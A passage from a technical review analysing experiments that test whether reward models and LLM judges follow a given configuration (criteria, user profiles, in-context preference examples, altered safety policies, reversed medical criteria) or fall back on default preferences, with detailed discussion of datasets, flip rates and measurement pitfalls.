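The undetermined constants affect these comparisons too. For unrelated prompts, the constants should roughly cancel on average. The experimenters drew those prompts at random from the same set, so each prompt serves about equally often as the right prompt and as the wrong one. For the related tasks, a language model wrote new prompts, which might have had lower constants than the originals.

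To test whether the related prompts lower the score of any response, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored a stock reply under the original and related prompts: "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." For the Skywork model in the demographic experiment, the stock reply scored highest under the original prompt no more often than chance. For an older Skywork model, it did so 47 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance, so part of that model's drop came from the prompts themselves.

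A configuration swap could include a stock reply for the same purpose, but its text would have to be chosen carefully. A two-sentence reply, for example, should score better under a request for brevity than under a request for detail, so the score difference would include this legitimate effect as well as the constant.

Other experiments hold the prompt fixed and change a demographic attribute in the item being scored. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) does this with image reward models and finds systematic score differences by race and gender across several datasets. Its matched images also differ in other visual ways, which may contribute to the score differences.

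*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) put a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer. The reward model then compared the two versions within one input, which removes the problem of constants. A model trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred the "woman" version about 90 percent of the time, and preferred "I am black." to "I am white." about 79 percent of the time. These preferences are opposite in direction to Skywork's shared shift. However, the added sentence describes the person answering, whereas the Skywork experiment changed the person in the prompt. The models and training data also differ.

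Kumar and colleagues also attached the sentences to pairs of different answers in which readers had preferred one. Without any added sentence, the model ranked 79 percent of the pairs correctly. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points when the preferred answer began "I am a man." and the other "I am a woman.", and it rose by about 6 points when the sentences were reversed. The model's preference between the sentences had decided nine in ten comparisons of identical answers, but it had a much smaller effect on accuracy when the answers differed. Rescoring identical text can show that a reward model reacts to a change, but whether the reaction alters a ranking depends on how far apart the competing responses' scores were before the change.

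## Experiments that rank the same two responses under opposite configurations

Scoring one response under different configurations leaves the default component undetermined. In a second group of experiments, a reward model ranks the same two responses under two configurations that should produce opposite orders. The undetermined constant cancels within each ranking, so if the same response wins both times, the model's default preference outweighs the configuration's effect.

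### Pairs that hold a configuration-blind model to 50 percent

When Pitis and colleagues began their work, no open dataset contained preferences that depended strongly on the configuration, so they built one called Reasonable Preference Reversal. They took 42,000 prompts with no single correct answer from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 Turbo write two criteria and two responses for each. GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed its own proposals against five requirements. Among other things, each criterion had to clearly favour a different response, reasonable people had to be able to hold either criterion, and both responses had to be of high quality. The quality requirement matters for measuring a default because it limits how far a difference in quality can justify preferring the same response under both criteria.

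About 32,000 prompts passed the review. For each criterion, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it. For the essays on pineapple pizza, one scenario describes a student writing for a nutrition class, and the other a student preparing for a business competition. Another round of filtering left 11,167 pairs, 1,000 of which formed the test set. Each pair supplies two opposed judgements, so each version of the dataset has over 20,000 judgements.

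To check the labels, Pitis and colleagues judged 100 criteria comparisons and 100 scenario comparisons themselves, with the labels hidden and the order randomised. They agreed with 97 percent of the criteria labels and 95 percent of the scenario labels. The table gives the accuracy of several models on the test set. UltraRM and Mistral RM are trained scalar models, and the Llama and GPT models are judges that grade each response separately.

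| Model | No configuration | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13 billion parameters) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM (7 billion) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

Without a configuration, UltraRM scores 52.3 percent rather than exactly 50, which suggests that the evaluation used one randomly chosen half of each pair. The results therefore limit the joint accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model is right under both configurations, but do not determine it. A model that prefers the same response under both configurations is right once and wrong once, so the share of pairs where this happens is at most twice the error rate. For UltraRM, that limit is about 25 percent of pairs with criteria and 45 percent with scenarios.

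The drop from criteria to scenarios may have causes other than stronger defaults. With a scenario, the model has to infer what the user would want, and it may infer the wrong preference or fail to infer one and fall back on its default. Ties also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy, without favouring either response. It graded each response with a whole number and often gave both the same grade, and Pitis and colleagues broke these ties at random.

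The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo also limited which defaults the test could reveal. Pitis and colleagues asked it for "orthogonal" criteria instead of direct opposites, so if one criterion concerned conciseness, the other was not supposed to concern detail. They also barred criteria about superficial aspects such as "level of detail" or "simplicity". These rules would exclude the bread example, which pairs a request for brevity with a request for a fuller explanation. Many items instead depend on whether a response contains a certain kind of content. A model can pick the nutritional essay from its mention of vitamin C, which is easier than choosing a short answer despite a strong bias toward long ones. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their effort to avoid ambiguous items made the judgements rather easy.

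### Asking for the worse response

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Pitis and colleagues reversed the usual preference for better responses. They took comparisons with a known winner from Preference Bench and from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. To each they added a criterion stating that the user was seeking bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed the criterion would mostly disagree with the original labels. The table shows how often each model still agreed with them.

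| Model | Arena, no configuration | Arena, "bad examples" | Preference Bench, no configuration | Preference Bench, "bad examples" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 77.1% | 71.9% | 88.8% | 46.7% |
| Mistral RM | 77.6% | 64.8% | 89.4% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) | 72.7% | 69.8% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70 billion) | 77.8% | 35.2% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 85.4% | 30.9% |

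UltraRM's agreement on the Arena comparisons fell only to 71.9 percent, whereas reversing every ranking would have lowered it to about 23 percent. Yet it chose correctly in 87.6 percent of cases when the criteria asked for one kind of good answer or another. The smaller Llama model hardly changed on either set. The two largest judges reversed most of their rankings, but still preferred the better response more often than they would have under full reversal. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may follow such an instruction better.

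One criterion, under which the response should make no sense and the rating should be random, is harder to interpret because its two halves conflict. Pitis and colleagues treated 50 percent agreement as ideal, but a model that favoured nonsense would choose the worse response and fall below 50 percent. UltraRM again stayed close to its default on the Arena comparisons, at 71.8 percent. The larger Llama judge fell to 28.9 percent on Preference Bench, which may reflect a reasonable reading of the instruction.

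### What training on reversals changes

Pitis and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral RM on about 34,000 comparisons to produce what they called a context-aware reward model. About 20,000 of the comparisons came from the reversal data, half with criteria and half with scenarios. The rest were ordinary UltraFeedback comparisons with a generic configuration such as "Overall quality". Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the reversal test from 86.7 to 98.5 percent with criteria and from 74.9 to 96.2 percent with scenarios. By the doubling argument, the same response can now win under both configurations in at most 3 percent of pairs with criteria and 8 percent with scenarios.

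Because the test items came from the same procedure as the training items, these gains are weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar configurations. A better test is Multifaceted Bench, a dataset by other researchers in which different system prompts for the same request call for different responses. The reversal-trained model was not trained on this dataset, and its accuracy rose from 67.9 to 78.7 percent. Accuracy fell to 64.1 percent for another version of Mistral RM, trained on 40,000 comparisons from the companion training set to Preference Bench. Those comparisons also come with criteria, but the criterion rarely changes which response is better. Including a criterion with every comparison was evidently not enough to teach the model to use it, though the two training sets also differ in other ways, such as how their criteria are written.

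The gains were smaller on general preference data to which Pitis and colleagues had added configurations. Accuracy rose from 83.3 to 87.1 percent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The fine-tuned model was also 2 points better there without a configuration, so only part of the gain came from using the configurations. On HHH, a set of 222 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 90.5 to 91.9 percent, a difference of about three comparisons.

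For Chatbot Arena, the configurations were GPT-4's guesses about what the user wanted. When GPT-4 saw only the prompt and the two responses, fine-tuning slightly lowered the model's accuracy, from 79.3 to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 85.9 to 90.9 percent. The second kind of configuration reveals information about the answer, so it tests whether a model can use a good description of the user, but not whether anyone could supply one in practice.

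Training almost eliminated the default on the reversal test, but the default was still visible when the configuration asked for bad examples. On the Arena comparisons, the context-aware model agreed with the original labels 51.8 percent of the time, down from 64.8 percent for the model it started from but well above the 23 percent that full reversal would produce. On Preference Bench, agreement fell to 29.3 percent. The training criteria always described something a reasonable person might want in a good answer, so a request for a bad one was held out from training.

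User profiles are a less extreme test, and they also show the direction of the default bias. GPT-4 Turbo judged the reversal test set as each of five invented users, and Pitis and colleagues measured how well reward models predicted those judgements.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | User 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware model, no profile | 64.9% | 78.0% | 31.3% | 37.0% | 53.0% |
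| Mistral RM, with profile | 77.7% | 83.6% | 66.1% | 64.1% | 62.1% |
| Context-aware model, with profile | 80.8% | 91.8% | 81.5% | 80.1% | 67.2% |

Without a profile, the context-aware model's rankings match most of user 2's preferences and contradict most of user 3's. With the profile, it predicts user 3's preferences about as well as user 1's, so the configuration usually overcomes the default. Before fine-tuning, Mistral RM was about 16 points less accurate on average for users 3 and 4 than for users 1 and 2, as would be expected if its default resembled the fine-tuned model's. After fine-tuning, the gap was about 6 points. User 5's preferences remain hard to predict even though the default neither helps nor hurts much, perhaps because that user's profile is less informative.

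The same method worked on Gemma 2B, a smaller reward model, which improved from 76.1 to 96.8 percent with criteria. Its gain on Multifaceted Bench was again smaller, from 59.7 to 68.1 percent.

### Finding the relevant preference in a long profile

Each reversal item gives the model one relevant criterion, but real profiles contain many facts that don't bear on the question. Ghate and colleagues designed EVALUESTEER to study this in October 2025. They combined each of 18 sets of values from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, with each of 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 profiles. The styles cover four choices: verbose or concise, difficult or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

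For each of 24 conversations, GPT-4o wrote two answers that took opposite positions on a survey statement, then rewrote them in the different styles. The verbose versions average 218 words and the concise ones 49. The benchmark has six comparisons for every combination of 288 profiles, 24 conversations and 4 style choices, or 165,888 in total. Four of the six compare answers with opposite value positions, in matched or mismatched styles, and two compare answers with the same position in different styles. Because all the comparisons reuse the same 24 conversations, they provide far less independent evidence than 165,888 unrelated comparisons would.

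Ghate and colleagues tested four judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two trained Skywork reward models. The best model's accuracy was about 42 percent without a profile and about 75 percent with the full profile. Accuracy exceeded 99 percent when the experimenters supplied only the value and style statements relevant to the comparison.

That last figure is largely a result of how they selected the items. They kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1, given just the relevant statements, always chose the right response. This confirms that those statements contain enough information to identify the right response, but it also removes any conversation in which GPT-4.1's own default overrode a clear statement of the user's wishes. The 25-point gap therefore mainly shows how much harder the task becomes when the relevant statement is somewhere among 200 others,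 and is weaker evidence about how often a model would resist an instruction it had identified.

The 42 percent accuracy is also odd, because Ghate and colleagues expected chance performance from a balanced dataset. Half the style profiles favour each style, so a model without a profile should be right half the time when only the style varies. The value profiles come from real people, who may not split evenly on every question. If more profiles conflicted with the model's value leanings than matched them, its overall accuracy would fall below 50 percent.

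Ghate and colleagues measured those leanings by counting which responses the models chose when given no profile. All six favoured secular over traditional positions, for example by choosing answers that gave little importance to God or national pride, and they leaned moderately towards self-expression over material security. They disagreed more on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Most preferred verbose, cold and difficult text, but Gemini-2.5-Flash clearly preferred concise answers. The paper describes a general preference for confident language, although its detailed results single out GPT-4.1-Mini.

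These are defaults, but they can't yet be called residual because no configuration specified anything else. The closest evidence on whether they persist is that, with the same prompting, the models were only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate for users with secular values than for those with traditional ones. A third of the comparisons do not depend on values, which dilutes the difference. Even so, a secular default that usually persisted under a traditional profile should have produced a much larger gap. Most of the errors with a full profile probably have another cause, such as overlooking the relevant statement.

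Results from asking judges to reason step by step support the same conclusion. Reasoning improved GPT-4.1-Mini by 5 to 6 points and Qwen-2.5-7B by 2 to 4 points when the configuration included values. In one example, GPT-4.1-Mini first chose a response that affirmed religious faith for a user to whom God was unimportant, a choice that cannot have come from a secular default. With reasoning, it identified the user's statement about God and chose the response that acknowledged secular alternatives. Neither Gemini-2.5-Flash nor Llama-3.1-8B improved, though Ghate and colleagues had limited the length of Gemini's output, which may explain its result.

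The models showed a different default when they had to choose between matching the user's values and matching the user's preferred style. One response took the user's position in a style the user disliked, and the other took a position the user didn't hold in the style the user preferred. The models had the full profile, but the prompt gave neither values nor style priority. On average, they chose the response with the preferred style about two times in three, a margin of 32.8 percentage points. The margin was 46.6 points for the Skywork model based on Qwen.

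One possible reason is that the few style statements in a profile are easier to find than the relevant value statement. Ghate and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with four style statements and four value statements, including at least one relevant value statement. The models still favoured style. This shows which kind of request they put first when the configuration doesn't rank the two, but nothing in the profile shows that they chose wrongly. A user might well prefer an opinion they disagree with in plain language to one they share in bureaucratic prose. The benchmark nevertheless counts the response that matches the user's values as correct in this condition, so part of the measured error depends on that convention.

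### Four responses and a request written for each

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) focused on style and used four responses instead of two. It described style on five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels. For each of 1,097 tasks, seven language models wrote responses to fit four style profiles. Any two profiles had to differ by at least 8 steps in total, out of a possible 20. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a request for each, intended to make that response the only suitable choice.

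In one task, the user asks for a definition of armed robbery. A request for a precise legal definition is paired with a terse, highly formal response, and a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop is paired with a casual, lengthy one. The configuration is part of the user's request, not a separate text. This is close to how people express preferences, but the two requests may also differ in other ways.

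As with opposed pairs, a model that always ranked the four responses in the same order would be right in exactly half of the pairwise comparisons. It would choose the best of the four exactly a quarter of the time. Among 24 configurations of reward models and judges, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 69.97 percent. The highest accuracy at choosing the best response was 49.27 percent, from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that Zhou and Li prompted to rank all four at once, and Skywork was 0.11 percentage points lower.

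Doubling Skywork's error rate gives an upper limit of 60 percent on the share of response pairs with the same winner under both requests. The true share may be lower, since some errors come from unstable judgements. Zhou and Li wrote two paraphrases of every request, and Skywork ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings only 58 percent of the time. But stable rankings don't show that a model follows the request, since a model that ignored it completely would be perfectly stable. Two models trained by direct preference optimization gave identical rankings 56 to 59 percent of the time, although their pairwise accuracy was only about 55 percent.

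Some low scores are caused by ties, which the scoring rule counts as errors. A judge that grades on a coarse scale will often give two responses the same grade. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a pairwise accuracy of 43.8 percent when it graded each response separately, which is lower than a judge would get by ignoring the request. When the same model acted as a verifier, its accuracy rose to 66.8 percent. How a judge produces its score can therefore matter more than which judge is used.

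UltraRM reached 87.6 percent on the criteria of Pitis and colleagues, but the best model in Zhou and Li's newer, larger comparison reached only 70 percent. One plausible reason is that Zhou and Li varied conciseness and other aspects of style, including some that the earlier instructions had ruled out as superficial. Their test is therefore more likely to expose strong style defaults, if reward models have them. The labels may also be less reliable, and a human score on the same comparisons would help show how much that matters. Accuracy doesn't show which styles a model favors when it is wrong, so the 70 percent could reflect a strong preference for one style or weak attention to all of them.

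### Reversing a user's past choices

A configuration can also consist of examples instead of a description of the user. A developer can put some of the user's past comparisons in the prompt, each with a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, and expect the reward model to infer the user's preferences. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by swapping the labels in the examples and leaving every response unchanged. If the original labels describe a user who prefers honest answers to merely helpful ones, the swapped labels describe someone with the opposite preference.

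Two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B, were trained as reward models. Each received four past comparisons with every new pair of responses. The users were simulated in three datasets. In UF-P-2, one user always prefers the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds users who care about following instructions and about truthfulness. PersonalLLM represents each user as a different mixture of ten existing reward models.

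Swapping a few labels in a user's history does not always change which response the user would choose on the new pair. Wang and colleagues therefore kept an item only if every simulated user whose preferences fit the altered history would choose the other response. They then counted how many of the predictions that were correct before the swap changed after it. The average flip rate was 14.05 percent, so the models made the same prediction after the swap in about 86 percent of cases.

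The examples did affect the models' predictions. On UF-P-2, they raised Qwen's accuracy on its training data from 48.4 to 97.1 percent and Llama's from 49.6 to 99.8 percent, but on new test items Qwen reached only 53.3 percent and Llama 51.9 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts in the content of the examples, such as which questions the user had asked, rather than on which response the user had chosen.

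The training setup plausibly allows such a shortcut. Each item came with four comparisons from a pool of 100, so the combination of comparisons can identify the item. A model that memorises the answer for each combination will do well in training without using the labels. Memorisation doesn't help with a new pair of responses, and swapping the labels leaves the combination unchanged, which would explain both the poor test accuracy and the low flip rate.

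Wang and colleagues instructed Qwen to pay attention to the labels during both training and testing, but this did not reliably help. On UF-P-2, the flip rate rose from 6.8 to 9.0 percent. On UF-P-4, it fell from 20.8 to 8.2 percent, and test accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Their remedy is a form of test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its weights while it is in use. For each past comparison, it takes the internal representation at the end of the chosen response, k⁺, and at the end of the rejected one, k⁻. It then updates a weight matrix W:

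W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vector v comes from the part of the model that produces the score and points in a direction associated with higher rewards. The step size is η. After the update, a new response tends to score higher if its representation resembles that of a response the user chose, and lower if it resembles that of one the user rejected. The prompt no longer needs to include the examples. Swapping the labels exchanges k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the sign of the update, so the model cannot process the history without using the labels.

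With this method, the average flip rate rose to 77.81 percent. Qwen's test accuracy rose from 53.3 to 75.4 percent on UF-P-2 and from 51.1 to 61.3 percent on PersonalLLM, but only from 60.5 to 64.0 percent on UF-P-4. A model must therefore react to the labels to predict these users, but reacting to them does not guarantee a correct prediction. A flip rate calculated only on initially correct answers also leaves out the cases the model initially got wrong.

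Multiplying initial accuracy by the flip rate (the share of initially correct answers that are also correct after the swap) gives a rough joint accuracy. For Qwen with ordinary examples on UF-P-2, this is about 4 percent (53.3 percent × 6.8 percent). For test-time training, the averages across all datasets and both models give about 52 percent. These estimates assume that the items eligible for the label swap resemble the rest of the test set.

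Wang and colleagues also prove a symmetry result for a simplified model with a single updated layer. If a user's history moves the margin between two new responses by some amount, reversing every label moves it by the same amount in the opposite direction. The margin before the update is the default component, d, and the movement is the following component, s, so reversing the labels changes the winner only if the movement is larger than the starting margin. The method leaves the default in place, which is one reason the flip rate can remain below 100 percent. Another is that the experiment swapped only some of the labels in a history, while the proof assumes all of them change.

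These results come from very small models with four examples each, so larger models may use the labels better. Written descriptions may also be easier to use than raw comparisons. When Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo turn 32 of a user's choices into a profile, their context-aware model predicted 76.2 percent of that user's other choices on average, compared with 52.8 percent without a profile and 80.3 percent with the true profile. One method that Wang and colleagues tested also converted the history into a written summary, but it reached only 51.8 percent with Qwen on UF-P-2. A small model's summary of four choices may leave out important information.

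### Whether the right answer really reverses

Yu and colleagues built RABench to test how well reward models follow principles. They generated a separate set of responses for each principle and prompt, so no two principles require opposite rankings of the same responses. A reward model can therefore score well on a principle because its default preference happens to agree with it.

If the same response wins under opposite configurations, the ranking reflects a default, provided the other response should have won under one of them. The studies support that condition in different ways. Wang and colleagues defined their users in advance, so they could derive the right answer from rules. Ghate and colleagues filtered with GPT-4.1 and had three in-house annotators check 200 responses. Zhou and Li had two language models review the items and a third settle disagreements, and they inspected a fifth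 of the items by hand.

Filtering with a language model can hide the defaults that the test is meant to find. Suppose the filtering model strongly prefers long answers. It may rate the detailed bread answer higher even when the user wants brevity, and reject the pair as badly constructed. The remaining items are then the ones on which defaults are easiest to overcome, so the test will understate how often other models with the same preference keep the same ranking when the configuration is swapped.

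Faulty labels, by contrast, raise the measured error rate. If the right answer does not reverse in 10 percent of pairs, a perfect model will choose the same response twice in those pairs and be marked wrong once, for an error rate of 5 percent. Pitis and colleagues disagreed with their own scenario labels at the same 5 percent rate. Their context-aware model had an error rate of only 3.8 percent on scenarios, so we cannot tell from this test whether its remaining errors come from a residual default or from pairs that should not have reversed.

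A pair can be uneven even when its label is correct. Ghate and colleagues note that on issues such as abortion, the response labelled "misaligned" with a position is sometimes merely neutral. For a user who holds the opposite position, the neutral response is then correct only because the other response is worse. If a model fails to choose it, the reason may be a default in favour of the first position, or it may be that little in the neutral response matches the user's profile.

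## Experiments that reverse a rule and record a verdict

Ranking experiments need two responses because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. But a pass/fail verdict has a fixed boundary, which the configuration sets. If a rule allows at most 50 words, an answer passes if it has 50 words or fewer and fails if it has more. An experimenter can therefore judge one answer under two rules and compare the verdicts directly.

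A judge's tendency to pass an answer, t, can be split into two components, as a margin can. The verdict is "pass" whenever t is above zero. Suppose rule A permits the answer and rule B forbids it. Then t is d + s under rule A and d − s under rule B, where s is the part that follows the rule and d is a bias towards one verdict regardless of the rule. As with rankings, both verdicts are right only if s is greater than |d|. The experimenter sees only the sign of t, so a judge that came close to changing its verdict looks the same as one that ignored the rule.

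When reversing a rule doesn't change a judge's verdict, a default is only one of three possible causes. Suppose a judge passes a 200-word answer about bread under "at least 50 words" and passes it again under "fewer than 50 words". The judge may favour detailed answers regardless of the rule. It may have misinterpreted the rule or miscounted the words. Or the person who reversed the rule may have typed "fewer than 500 words" by mistake, in which case the second pass is correct. Four studies from 2026 use this design, and their results differ in how well they distinguish these causes.

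### Altered safety policies

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* asked 13 judges whether user prompts were safe under a given policy. Ten were general chat models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three were fine-tuned for safety classification. The base policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. In most categories, it treats neutral information as safe and content that promotes or encourages the harm as unsafe.

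The experimenters then altered the policy in two ways. One version classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of a listed category as unsafe, so even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" became unsafe. Human annotators had already recorded each prompt's category and severity, so the experimenters could derive the correct label under each altered policy from those records.

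The paper's measure of steerability is a flip rate. For a base policy s, an altered policy s′ and N prompts, it is:

Steer = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)]

Here f is the judge's verdict on prompt xᵢ, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the verdict changes and 0 otherwise. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges changed about 5 percent of their verdicts on average, although the altered policies required changes to more than 15 percent.

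At most a third of the required changes can have occurred, so the gap to full reversal was at least two-thirds. It may have been larger, because the formula also counts changes that the policy did not call for. If w is the share of prompts whose correct label changes, h the flip rate among those prompts and u the flip rate among the others, then:

observed flip rate = w × h + (1 − w) × u

When w, the share of verdicts that should change, is 15 percent, an observed change rate of 5 percent could mean that the judges changed a third of those verdicts and no others. It could also mean that they changed 5 percent of those verdicts and 5 percent of the rest, in which case the changes had nothing to do with the policy. Accuracy helps to distinguish these cases. It fell by up to 15 percentage points under the altered policies, about as much as it would for a judge that had been right on the affected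 prompts and kept all its verdicts.

Removing the base policy changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 points. The judges' built-in standards evidently agreed with the policy, so accuracy under it, like accuracy on Preference Bench, is weak evidence of whether a judge uses its configuration. The paper found no reliable correlation between accuracy and steerability. Judges that changed more verdicts under one altered policy tended to change more under the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least.

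### The ball-sports rule and the renamed labels

The judges might have failed because they could not apply an unusual definition of "unsafe". To check this, the experimenters wrote a policy that made any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe. They tested the judges on 240 generated texts: 100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports and 100 about subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges classified more than 95 percent of the texts correctly. With the ordinary safety policy in the prompt instead, accuracy against the same labels was 58 percent, which is what a judge would get by calling every text safe.

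Most judges can therefore apply a strange rule when it doesn't conflict with what they learned about safety. But recognising a ball sport is easier than deciding whether a text about self-harm is neutral, so the control does not show that they could apply the altered policies.

The experimenters also applied the ball-sports rule to the multilingual prompts, none of which mention sports. Under this rule, the correct verdict for every prompt is "safe", even for those that promote hatred. The Claude models, the small multilingual model Tiny Aya and NVIDIA's Nemotron safety model were wrong on more than 15 percent of the prompts. These errors are direct evidence of a default, because the only rule the models were given provided no reason to call the content unsafe.

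But most judges did label the harmful prompts safe under the ball-sports rule. If a fixed bias against harmful content had kept verdicts from changing under the altered policies, it should have done the same here. Judges may miss the changed clause in the altered policies because those policies closely resemble an ordinary safety policy, while the ball-sports rule plainly does not. If so, the default lies partly in the judge's prior about what a safety policy contains.

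The most informative control renamed the labels "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety from the instructions. The judges still sorted the same prompts by the same five topics. Steerability more than doubled on the multilingual prompts but still fell short of the required rate.

The improvement with neutral labels suggests that the words "safe" and "unsafe" bias a judge toward the boundary it learned in training. The judges still had to recognise the same content and apply the same conditions, so neutral labels should not have helped if the judges had misunderstood the prompts or been unable to apply the new boundaries. Renaming the labels reduces the lean d without making the policy easier to understand.

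That last assumption is not fully supported, because the experimenters changed more than the names. The original prompt defines low and high severity for each topic and says that high severity is unsafe. The renamed version directly states which content belongs in category 1 and which in category 2, so the judge has one less step to work through. The paper notes that accuracy under the base policy was similar in both versions. But the judges were equally accurate on the base policy's labels even when the prompt contained no policy, so this comparison cannot show that the two versions are equally easy to follow. Replacing only the words "safe" and "unsafe" in the original prompt would be a cleaner test.

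More flips also did not always mean more correct verdicts. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The "novel" prompts are in English and refer to slang or events from after July 2024.

| | Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe: "safe/unsafe" | Same policy: "1/2" | Any mention unsafe: "safe/unsafe" | Same policy: "1/2" |
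|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | 57.5% | 68.1% | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Multilingual prompts with a model's reply | 68.9% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 49.4% |
| Novel prompts | 62.5% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 62.9% |
| Novel prompts with a model's reply | 66.8% | 69.0% | 62.1% | 69.4% |

Renaming the labels raised accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, but by less than 3 points in four of them. In one comparison it lowered accuracy by 19 points, to the level of guessing. The evidence for a default is strongest for the multilingual prompts under the first altered policy, where accuracy rose by more than 10 points.

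### Medical criteria and their opposites

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* uses 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. The responses came from two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote a reversed version of a criterion for each conversation, and the experimenters inspected the pairs by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then decided whether the response satisfied each version.

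| | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| "Satisfied" both times | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| "Violated" both times | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

In nearly all the cases where the verdict did not flip, the judge found that the response violated both the criterion and its reversal. Across both versions, it answered "violated" 91 percent of the time for Gemma and 81 percent for Llama. If every reversal were an exact opposite, each response would violate exactly one version, and the correct figure would be 50 percent.

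A judge can be right to answer "violated" for both a rule and its reversal, because the two need not be exact opposites, so this result may not show a strong lean towards "violated". For example, a 100-word answer breaks both "at most 50 words" and "at least 200 words". Similarly, a medical criterion might require the correct starting dose of a drug and its reversal an incorrect dose, and a response that mentions no dose violates both. The judge was the same in both columns, so the large difference between them also suggests that the responses affect the result.

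A companion experiment held the criterion fixed and reversed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it, and the judge graded each as pass or fail. Of 493 valid pairs, the judge graded both responses correctly in 186 (37.7 percent) and both incorrectly in 88 (17.8 percent). It gave both responses the same verdict in the remaining 219.

The judge got 591 of the 986 individual verdicts right, or 60 percent. Random guessing would get 50 percent right, with both verdicts right in a quarter of the pairs. The judge was therefore not much better than chance at deciding whether a response meets a criterion. Some of the responses may also have missed their target despite a manual check, because a small model wrote them. Whatever the cause, a judge this inaccurate under a single criterion will miss many flips when the criterion changes, even if it has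 no default.

In the companion experiment, the judge answered "satisfied" about half the time, so it has no general lean towards "violated" when a response addresses the criterion. This makes it more plausible that the original experiment produced many "violated" verdicts because many responses satisfied neither version of the criterion, although the judge might also treat reversed wording differently.

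There is some evidence that a criterion's wording affects the judge's verdict. A classifier given only the text of a criterion, not the response, predicted the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88 percent. This may be partly because some criteria are hard to satisfy, but criteria that the judge marked as violated also contained words such as "not" and "fail" more often. Reversing a criterion often adds or removes a "not", so the change in wording could affect the verdict separately from the change in meaning.

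The 16.8 and 32.2 percent figures may overstate how often the judge followed the reversal. Nobody had labelled the original responses, so a change in either direction counted as correct. In the companion experiment, where the intended verdicts were known, about a third of the changes went the wrong way.

### Deleting only the violated rule

Deleting a rule avoids the difficulty of writing its opposite. *LPG* deleted from each list only the rules that the content violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict.

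The reported flip rate was 64 percent for Qwen3-4B, a general chat model, and 82 percent for the version that reasons before answering. It was 36 percent for DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply rules that the user supplies. The paper concludes that this training eroded the model's ability to reason about policies. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because DynaGuard-8B also has twice as many parameters as the other two. Still, DynaGuard-8B called content unsafe in most cases after the relevant rule no longer applied, so it seems to judge the content more than the rules.

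The test only covers changes from "unsafe" to "safe", so a model that tends to answer "safe" can appear to follow the rules. All three models did tend to answer "safe" when the experimenters deleted every rule. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell below 6 percent.

Qwen3-4B leaned towards "safe" even with the full list. Its accuracy of 63 percent and F1 of 27 percent imply that it correctly flagged about 7 percent of all items. The reasoning version correctly flagged about 21 percent, so Qwen3-4B must have missed at least two-thirds of the violations.

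A flip rate of 64 percent therefore can't mean that 64 percent of all violating items moved from "unsafe" to "safe". Either it covers only the items the model originally flagged, or it includes items the model called safe both times. On the second reading, a model that always answered "safe" would score 100 percent. DynaGuard's result is easier to interpret because, on either reading, the model answered "unsafe" after the deletion for 64 percent of the items counted.

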